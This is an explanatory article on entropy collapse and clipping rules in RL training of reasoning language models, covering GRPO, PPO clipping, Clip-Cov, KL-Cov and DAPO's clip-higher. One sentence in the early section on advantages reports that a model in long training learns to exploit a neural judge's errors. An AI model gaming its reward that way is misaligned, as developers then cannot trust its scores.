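# Entropy collapse and clipping rules in large-scale reinforcement learning of reasoning models

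## Clipped policy updates and policy entropy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several responses to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make right responses more probable and wrong ones less so. The method does not require written solutions for the model to copy. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer.

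Over a long training run, the model's choice of words tends to become less random. Researchers call this entropy collapse when it happens quickly. In the worst cases, sixteen attempts at a problem are nearly identical, which leaves little to learn from because the method learns by comparing attempts. One influence on how fast randomness falls is the clipping rule, a part of the optimizer that limits how far one batch of data can change the model. The rule switches off the training signal from some tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Clip-higher, CISPO and GSPO, three well-known departures from the standard recipe, all change this rule.

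### From sampled responses to advantages

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given a prompt $x$ and the text so far. Together, these probability distributions form the model's policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are the weights. Sampling tokens one at a time from the policy produces a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$.

Training starts by drawing a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 per question for its reasoning model, as did *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. A checker then scores each response by running code against test cases or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. *DAPO* made this comparison easier by rewriting its 17,000 problems so that every answer is an integer. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning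 problems because it found that a model in long training learns to exploit the judge's errors.

A raw score is a poor guide by itself, since a correct answer to an easy problem carries little information. What the optimizer uses is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response scored than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

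Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced this calculation as the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response would score. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory that network would take up.

Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The 16 advantages sum to zero. *DAPO* uses rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages because the normalization cancels any shift or rescaling. If only one response were correct,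 its advantage would be about +3.87 and that of each wrong response about −0.26, so a correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer.

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. A muddled step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer therefore gets the same +1.73 advantage as the rest of the solution, and this misassigned credit averages out only over many groups. When all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

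### The REINFORCE gradient and the importance ratio

The oldest way to turn advantages into a weight update is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $A_t$ the advantage of token $t$. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights along it, a negative advantage against it. The logarithm comes from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the derivative of an average over all possible responses into an average that a sample can estimate. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows, subtracting a baseline that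 does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy.

The expectation is over responses drawn from the current policy, but training doesn't follow this exactly. Generating text is the slow part of training a reasoning model, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so engineers generate one large batch and take several gradient steps on it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, with one weight update for each. The *DAPO* setup also uses 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts, and 16 updates. The first update changes the model, so the remaining 15 are off-policy updates, meaning gradient steps on responses that an earlier version of the model generated.

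To correct for the difference, the optimizer weights each token by its importance ratio:

$$r_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

A token's ratio is its probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If a token had probability 0.10 when it was generated and has 0.13 a few updates later, its ratio is 1.3. At the start of each batch the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1, and the ratios drift as updates accumulate. The original *DeepSeekMath* run used one update per batch, so every ratio was still 1 when the update was computed and clipping had no effect.

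The mixture-of-experts design, which many of the largest models use, disturbs the ratio further. In these models, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (experts). A modest change in the weights can send the same token to different experts, and its probability may then jump.

The other disturbance is the training–inference mismatch. Most systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, because their numerical routines and precision differ. Lambert points out that if the ratio's denominator comes from the generation software, the ratio already differs from 1 before any update.

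### What the clip removes

Simply maximizing $r_{i,t} A_i$ over several updates can carry the policy very far from the model that produced the data, where the data are no longer a good guide. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a cheap remedy, known as PPO, and GRPO took it over almost unchanged. In GRPO's form, each token contributes the term

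$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, $\operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)$. The optimizer maximizes the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses.

The function $\operatorname{clip}$ replaces a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. Some later methods replace $\varepsilon$ with separate values, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ for the lower bound and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ for the upper. The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, which *DAPO* and many others have since dropped.

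The usual setting is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which comes from experiments rather unlike language modelling. Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They scored results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. With neither clipping nor another penalty, the average was −0.39, negative because of one task on which the policy ended training far worse than it began. These results are good evidence that some limit helps when a batch is used for many updates, but weak evidence that 0.2 is the right limit for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

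What the clip does to a token depends on which term the minimum selects. If it selects the unclipped term, the token contributes $r_{i,t} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the gradient, which is the REINFORCE contribution times the ratio. If it selects the clipped term with the ratio outside the range, that term is a constant, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Inside the range the two terms coincide and nothing changes. Outside it there are four combinations, shown here for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the advantages from the worked example:

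| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 1.5 (above the range) | 2.60 | 2.08 | clipped | zero |
| +1.73 | 0.5 (below the range) | 0.87 | 1.39 | unclipped | raises the token's probability |
| −0.58 | 0.5 (below the range) | −0.29 | −0.46 | clipped | zero |
| −0.58 | 3.0 (above the range) | −1.73 | −0.69 | unclipped | lowers the token's probability |

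The gradient vanishes only when a token's probability has already moved far in the direction its advantage favors. The upper clip removes the gradient for a token from a good response that has become much more probable, and the lower clip removes it for a token from a bad response that has become much less probable. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the optimizer can still correct it.

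Clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, in the words of Schulman and colleagues, but it does not prevent the ratio from moving there. A token with a ratio of 1.19 still has its full gradient, and the next step can carry the ratio well past 1.2. The clipped token's gradient is then zero, which does nothing to bring the ratio back. All tokens also share the same weights, so an update meant for one token shifts the probabilities of others, including clipped ones. Lambert's description of clipping as ensuring that the policy cannot change too drastically in one update is stronger than his own case-by-case account supports.

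Clipping does not limit the update from a token with a negative advantage and a high ratio. Such a token comes from a wrong response but has become more probable since the model wrote it. Lowering its probability is reasonable, but the size of the update grows in proportion to the ratio, so at a ratio of 50 it is fifty times the REINFORCE contribution. Lambert lists this kind of dominance by a single token among the problems with per-token ratios on long responses and large sparse models.

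DeepSeek's researchers reported that a low $\varepsilon$ cuts off the gradients of a significant number of tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. They passed over each batch only once, so each response was used in exactly one of the 16 updates. If earlier updates on other responses have already pushed one of its tokens past the relevant bound, that token never contributes a gradient of its own. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, they set $\varepsilon$ to 10. The clipping range $1 \pm \varepsilon$ then runs from −9 to 11, and the lower bound has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

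### Policy entropy and entropy collapse

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For the next token after the text $s$, with vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s) = -\sum_{a \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A model certain of its next token has entropy 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, ten give 2.30, and a choice split 99 to 1 gives only 0.06. Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over the tokens of sampled responses. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, take the average within each response first and then across the $N$ responses of a mini-batch:

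$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $s_{i,t}$ the prompt plus everything written before token $t$. It is a coarse summary. An average of 0.3 nats could come from mild uncertainty everywhere, or from long stretches of near-certainty broken by a few real choices. Still, it tracks something that matters: in the training runs of Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, lower entropy went closely with less varied responses.

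Entropy collapse is a fast fall of this average towards zero during training, and many research groups have observed it. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with plain PPO or GRPO, entropy dropped quickly and the responses within some groups became nearly identical. This limits what the model can learn from group advantages. If the model takes some alternative first step with probability 0.01, that step appears at least once in about 15% of groups of 16 responses. At probability 0.001 it appears in fewer than 2%, and a step that no response contains cannot receive a positive advantage. Identical responses also receive identical rewards, so their advantages are zero. Lower entropy may not always harm the final model, however, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites several studies in which reducing it helped.

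### Measuring accuracy over several tries

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature, and they respond differently to a loss of variety. Mean@k, which some papers write avg@k, is the average accuracy over $k$ tries at each problem. The *DAPO* team ran its test set 32 times and reported the average, mostly to steady a noisy number. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Estimating it from exactly $k$ tries is noisy, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and used

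$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked without replacement from the $n$, are all wrong. For the problem with 4 correct responses out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@4 is 0.73 and pass@8 is 0.96.

A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half of the problems and never the rest both have a mean@8 of 50%. Pass@8 is above 99% for the first model but 50% for the second, because repeated tries don't help it solve more problems. Chen and colleagues saw the same dependence on variety when they changed the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

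Jin and colleagues used both measures to study the effects of off-policy updates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with both clipping bounds at 0.2, and made one, two or four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster and raised the reward on the training problems. On the mathematics tests, average accuracy over 64 tries rose by less than 1%, and average pass@64 fell.

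## Why entropy falls in training, and whether that limits accuracy

In most training runs, accuracy rises while entropy falls, and the two level off at about the same time. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that training uses up entropy to gain accuracy, so accuracy stops rising once entropy is exhausted. Their evidence came from training 11 base models (models without instruction tuning) on mathematics and programming problems and measuring accuracy on eight public benchmarks. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families.

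The setup was close to standard, with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, eight responses to each of 512 prompts per batch, and no term in the objective to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

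### The fitted law and its ceiling

When Cui and colleagues plotted validation accuracy $R$ against policy entropy $\mathcal{H}$, the points from each run lay close to a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and training set, so accuracy has a ceiling of $b - a$, reached at zero entropy, where $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ equals 1. In a run that starts at 0.6 nats, accuracy rises by $a(e^{0.6} - 1) \approx 0.82a$ as entropy falls to zero. At 0.05 nats, only about $0.05a$ of that gain remains, or 6% of the total, however long training continues.

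For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps and used the curve to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve stayed the same when they replaced GRPO with either of two algorithms that compute advantages differently, but it changed with the training data. The coefficients also varied smoothly with model size, so the researchers could use small models to estimate what a larger one in the same family would reach.

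A close fit is only limited evidence that training trades entropy for accuracy. Between 0 and 0.6 nats, the curve is nearly straight, with its slope changing only from $a$ to $1.8a$. Two quantities that both change fast at first and then flatten together will lie near a straight line when plotted against each other, whatever connects them. The fit could therefore arise whether low entropy stops the learning or the learning lowers entropy as a side effect.

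Average entropy can fall as a side effect of rising accuracy because wrong responses tend to have higher entropy than right ones. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) measured token entropy separately in right and wrong responses from 12 trained models. Wrong responses had higher entropy in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 when both groups answered the same questions. Overall entropy is a weighted average of the two groups. If right responses average 0.2 nats and wrong ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26, with no loss of variety within either group.

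Cui and colleagues did not claim that the law is universal. They noted that studies with other starting models, or with training data that the model had not generated, had found different entropy patterns.

### The covariance between probability and advantage

Whether or not entropy limits accuracy, its fall has an explanation that fits in a few lines of calculus. Cui and colleagues adapted it from a derivation by Jiacai Liu. A language model gives each token $a$ a raw score $z_a$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

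$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Start with what happens to the entropy when one logit rises slightly. Differentiating $\mathcal{H} = -\sum_b \pi_b \log \pi_b$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + \mathcal{H})$$

The bracket is positive when $\pi_a$ is larger than $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$. Raising a token's logit sharpens the distribution if the token's probability is above this threshold and flattens it if the probability is below.

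An update changes all the logits at once, by amounts $\Delta z_a$. To first order, the change in entropy is the sum of the separate effects:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + \mathcal{H})\,\Delta z_a = -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

The average of $\log \pi_a$ under the policy is $-\mathcal{H}$, so the bracket is the log-probability minus its mean, and the sum is a covariance. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already probable.

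What remains is to connect $\Delta z_a$ with the advantage. The optimizer climbs the gradient of the expected advantage $\sum_b \pi_b A_b$. If the advantages average to zero under the policy, the derivative with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi_a A_a$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$. A more expensive variant, the natural policy gradient, corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution. It changes the logit by $\eta A_a$, which gives the simplest form of the result:

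$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ A_a)$$

Suppose the model chooses between three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A correct token earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a token's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then the sum, over the three tokens, of probability times log-probability times advantage.

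| Probability | Log-probability | Advantage, only the 0.90 token right | Contribution | Advantage, only the 0.01 token right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.105 | +0.10 | −0.0095 | −0.01 | +0.0009 |
| 0.09 | −2.408 | −0.90 | +0.1950 | −0.01 | +0.0022 |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −0.90 | +0.0414 | +0.99 | −0.0456 |
| Covariance | | | **+0.227** | | **−0.042** |

If only the common token is right, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts a drop of 0.0227 nats from the starting value of 0.358, and an exact calculation gives a drop of 0.0222 nats. If only the 1% token is right, entropy rises by about 0.004 nats.

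Both cases occur in training, but not equally often. If the model's confidence is accurate, the common token is right 90% of the time, the second token 9% and the rare one 1%. The second case gives a covariance of about −0.185, but the average covariance, weighted by how often each case occurs, is still +0.187. A model with accurate confidence therefore loses entropy on average, because its most probable token is usually right. Cui and colleagues likewise attribute the large covariance early in training to well-calibrated confidence.

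Actual training uses the ordinary gradient, whose extra factor of $\pi_a$ makes the imbalance worse. The covariances in the two tabulated cases become about +0.036 and −0.0023. Their signs stay the same, but the first is now about 16 times the second in magnitude, up from 5.

The derivation treats every logit as a separate adjustable number, but in a neural network all logits depend on the same weights, so the result needs checking. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch and computed the covariance by treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance started large and shrank but stayed positive. The drop in entropy at each step followed a similar curve, though they overstate the similarity in their abstract by calling the match exact. Covariance was higher on easy problems than on hard ones, where the responses the model prefers are less often correct.

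Yu and colleagues checked this more precisely by computing the covariance over the entire vocabulary between successive saved versions of their models. It gave the correct direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Because they used the observed logit changes, the result supports the first part of the derivation but doesn't test the link from advantages to logits.

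### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

The traditional way to keep entropy up is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. Cui and colleagues tried this first and found the result very sensitive to the bonus's weight. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. Penalizing distance from a fixed reference model also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

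They then looked for the tokens most responsible for the fall. Each token $y_i$ in a batch of $N$ gets a score, the product of two deviations from the batch average:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i) = \Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j)\Big)\Big(A(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_j A(y_j)\Big)$$

The scores are extremely uneven. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.654. Both of the proposed methods act only on tokens in this tail:

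- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those that score between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes their gradients.
- KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model. It keeps their gradients but adds a penalty for moving away from the probabilities of the model that generated the responses. It does without the usual clip on the importance ratio.

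The tail, with scores between 1 and 5, consists mostly of improbable tokens in wrong responses. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the first bracket is at most the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$, which is roughly the policy entropy. With eight responses per prompt, the largest possible advantage is about 2.6. At an entropy of 0.3 nats, even a completely certain token in the only right response therefore scores about 0.8. Higher scores mostly require both brackets to be negative, which happens when an improbable token appears in a wrong response. Clip-Cov therefore mainly stops the optimizer from making these tokens even less likely.

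Yu and colleagues measured results consistent with this. In most of their trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in wrong responses, but about 5% to 13% in right ones.

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods with plain GRPO and with clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28. All runs used the *DAPO* mathematics problems and eight updates per batch. The scores are their averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

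| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These averages differ from the plain means of the seven benchmark scores in the table. Ranking by plain means gives the same order at 32B, but at 7B it puts Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov, 41.7 to 41.1. The gap between the two methods at 7B is too small to mean much.

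At 32B the improvement is larger but varies by benchmark. KL-Cov scored about 15 points higher than GRPO on each of two AIME sets, which contain only 30 problems each from a difficult American competition. On the easier MATH500 set, it scored 0.4 points higher. After GRPO's entropy leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Clip-higher also raised entropy and helped early on, but its runs became unstable and their accuracy later declined.

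Other groups have had mixed results with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B of 50.7 with Clip-Cov and 50.5 with KL-Cov, compared with 45.5 for GRPO and 49.8 for clip-higher. Jin and colleagues trained the same model and found no gain over GRPO. Clip-Cov and GRPO both scored 45.0, and KL-Cov scored 43.5. Yu and colleagues found that KL-Cov beat GRPO by 4 points at 7B but trailed it by 1 at 3B.

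*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained on very little hardware. The agent's entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the next two. Clip-higher alone was not enough in the fourth version. In the fifth, with Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated with decreasing amplitude.

### Clipping bounds, reused data and positive advantages

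Jin and colleagues asked which parts of the training setup determine how far entropy falls. Plain GRPO with four updates per batch reduced their model's entropy from 0.366 nats to 0.018. The clipping bounds made a large difference. Raising the upper bound to 1.28 left entropy at 0.539, higher than before training. Lowering the lower bound to 0.72 gave 0.016, and raising it to 0.88 gave 0.047. With no clipping at all, entropy ended at 0.067 and accuracy was no worse, at least with so few updates per batch.

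Making more updates per batch speeds up the change in entropy, whether the other settings are lowering or raising it. Under the default bounds, one update per batch left entropy at 0.118, two at 0.023 and four at 0.018. With the upper bound raised to 1.28, entropy rose during training, and additional updates made it rise faster.

Less varied training problems also led to lower entropy. The researchers trained on subsets of the roughly 17,000 problems, chosen either at random or by a clustering method that gave less diverse sets. Smaller subsets led to lower final entropy. At every size except 5,031 problems, the less diverse subset led to lower final entropy than the random one. Training on a clustered subset of 616 problems still gave accuracy comparable to training on the full set, so lower entropy did not clearly reduce accuracy in that case.

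Whether an update lowers or raises entropy depends mostly on the sign of the advantage. When the model samples a token with probability $\pi$ and positive advantage $A$, the update raises that token's logit in proportion to $(1-\pi)A$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability times $A$. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already probable, positive advantages usually concentrate the distribution further. Negative advantages reverse the direction of these changes and spread probability out. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses the same distinction in a method that steers entropy towards a target, and the paper includes a proof that positive samples lower entropy and negative samples raise it.

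To test the idea, Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with non-negative advantage, and entropy fell to 0.015, the lowest value in the study. When they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantage, it rose to 0.884. Rare tokens in wrong answers can still dominate the extreme scores that Clip-Cov acts on because each has a large effect, even though probable tokens in right answers are far more numerous.

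Mean accuracy over 64 tries on five mathematics benchmarks was 42.3% after training on only the non-negative tokens, 42.7% on only the non-positive ones, and 45.0% on both. The researchers therefore kept all tokens but varied the weight of the positive ones. The best version lowered that weight when entropy was below 0.2 nats and raised it when entropy was above. Entropy ended at 0.187 nats and accuracy at 45.7%, less than a percentage point above plain GRPO.

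In this experiment, choosing tokens by covariance rather than at random kept entropy higher but barely changed accuracy. Clip-Cov reached 45.0% accuracy with a final entropy of 0.209, while removing the gradients of a small random set of positive-advantage tokens reached 44.9% with a final entropy of 0.058.

### Entropy collapse without off-policy updates

The clipping bounds influence entropy, and Park and colleagues show that the standard clip itself pushes entropy down. But entropy can also collapse without clipping. The covariance derivation contains no importance ratios and no clip, so entropy should fall even when every ratio is 1.

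Xu and colleagues ran that experiment. In both of their main runs, each batch contained eight responses to each of 32 prompts. Plain GRPO split these 256 responses into mini-batches and made eight updates. The strictly on-policy version made one update on the whole batch before generating the next, so clipping never took effect.

Entropy collapsed along nearly the same path in both runs. It started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The on-policy run was still more accurate, averaging 50.1% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. The gap was similar with a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, where the on-policy run averaged 50.1% and GRPO 44.8%.

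It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from using fresh data, because the on-policy run also had a larger batch for each update and, to compensate, a learning rate 2.83 times as high. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint of each run by its average score on the test benchmarks, which inflates every method's reported score to some extent.

The higher learning rate may also explain why Jin and colleagues saw entropy fall less, to 0.118 nats, with one update per batch. They changed only the number of updates, so their one-update run took a quarter as many gradient steps on each batch as their four-update run.

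To counter the fall without any clipping, Xu and colleagues estimated each token's effect on entropy from its probability and advantage. They then scaled up the updates that raise entropy by a factor of $1+\lambda$ and scaled down those that lower it by $1-\lambda$. If $D$ is the total estimated decrease in a batch and $I$ the total increase, the two balance when

$$\lambda = \frac{D - I}{D + I}$$

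This kept entropy steady and raised the average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.1% to 52.4%. The correction was small, with $\lambda$ averaging about 0.001 over the run. Fixing $\lambda$ at that value gave 49.8%, no better than ordinary on-policy training, so any benefit came from adjusting the balance batch by batch.

### Testing the law across methods

The law still works well for one base model trained on one dataset with nothing added to control entropy. In that case, a team can use the first few dozen steps to estimate where accuracy will level off. But the law does not reliably predict what happens when the training method changes. Cui and colleagues themselves saw no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level that their interventions produced.

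The runs of Jin and colleagues show how far apart the two can move. All of the following started from the same model and used four updates per batch, and the accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Final entropy (nats) | Mean@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
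| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 60 across methods, while mean accuracy stays within about 3 points. A rough calculation shows that the curve from one method transfers badly to another. The untrained model had 0.366 nats and 20.4% accuracy, and plain GRPO ended at 0.018 nats and 45.0%. The law's curve through those two points gives about 5% accuracy at clip-higher's entropy, where the measured value was 44.0%, and a negative accuracy for the run on non-positive advantages.

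The adaptive bonus is the clearest evidence that a model doesn't have to lose entropy to gain accuracy. It pushed entropy back up whenever it fell below the untrained model's level, and accuracy still more than doubled. But the extra entropy helped little, since the run finished only 0.4 points above GRPO.

The direction of the relationship between entropy and accuracy depended on the benchmark. During training on mathematics alone, lower entropy went with higher mean accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (a rank correlation of −0.89) but with lower accuracy on IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow instructions (+0.63). The correlations on the mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to +0.42.

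The ceiling also depends on more than the model and data. Xu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same dataset with GRPO and with its on-policy version. Entropy fell to near zero in both cases, but the accuracies differed by 4.6 points. Cui and colleagues had found the same curve for several algorithms, but those algorithms differed in how they computed advantages, and the study did not test a change in the update schedule.

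Yu and colleagues tested the relationship between entropy and accuracy across methods by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two other GRPO variants. No method was best at both sizes, and the ranking by accuracy did not match the ranking by entropy. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest average over five benchmarks (27.8%) but one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but scored 23.4%. At 7B, KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.7%.

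GTPO, one of the two other variants, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. When the model always chose its most probable next token, GTPO still solved 61.0% of MATH500 at 3B and 71.0% at 7B, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. GTPO's scores were not far below GRPO's, which suggests that near-zero entropy does not by itself prevent a model from learning.

The 7B Clip-Cov run failed in a different way. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response was then wrong, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and the Clip-Cov rule rarely found a token to act on. An accuracy forecast from entropy alone gives no warning of this kind of failure.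 (The results table lists 72.8% for the same step-3,600 checkpoint, a discrepancy that the paper leaves unexplained, but the collapse is far larger than the difference.)

In these experiments, the researchers ran each configuration only once, used models from a single family, and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. Some benchmarks had only 30 or 40 problems, so several of the differences between methods could be noise. The evidence is good enough to reject a fixed ranking by entropy, but not to establish which method is best.

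Low entropy appears to reduce accuracy when the model gets many tries. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, pass@64 was 67.7% in the run with the lowest final entropy, below the untrained model's 68.4%. It was 71.3% for GRPO and between 72% and 76% in every run that ended at about 0.2 nats or more. Increasing final entropy from 0.2 to 0.9 nats brought no further gain.

GTPO had the same drawback. Its pass@64 on MATH500 was 85.6% at 3B and 89.6% at 7B, compared with 93.0% at both sizes for GRPO and 92.8% and 94.8% for the untrained models. Yu and colleagues also grouped valid solutions by mathematical strategy and estimated how much of the original range of strategies each model retained. GTPO retained the least at both sizes, about 84% and 86%, although its single-answer accuracy was close to GRPO's.

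## Raising the upper clipping bound: DAPO

Clip-higher, the best-known remedy for entropy collapse, raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. *DAPO* proposed it in March 2025, together with several other changes to GRPO.

### The run that stalled at 30%

The DAPO team wanted to match DeepSeek's score of 47% on AIME 2024, which DeepSeek had reached by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. The team's first attempt, with plain GRPO, reached 30%. They attributed the shortfall to entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training.

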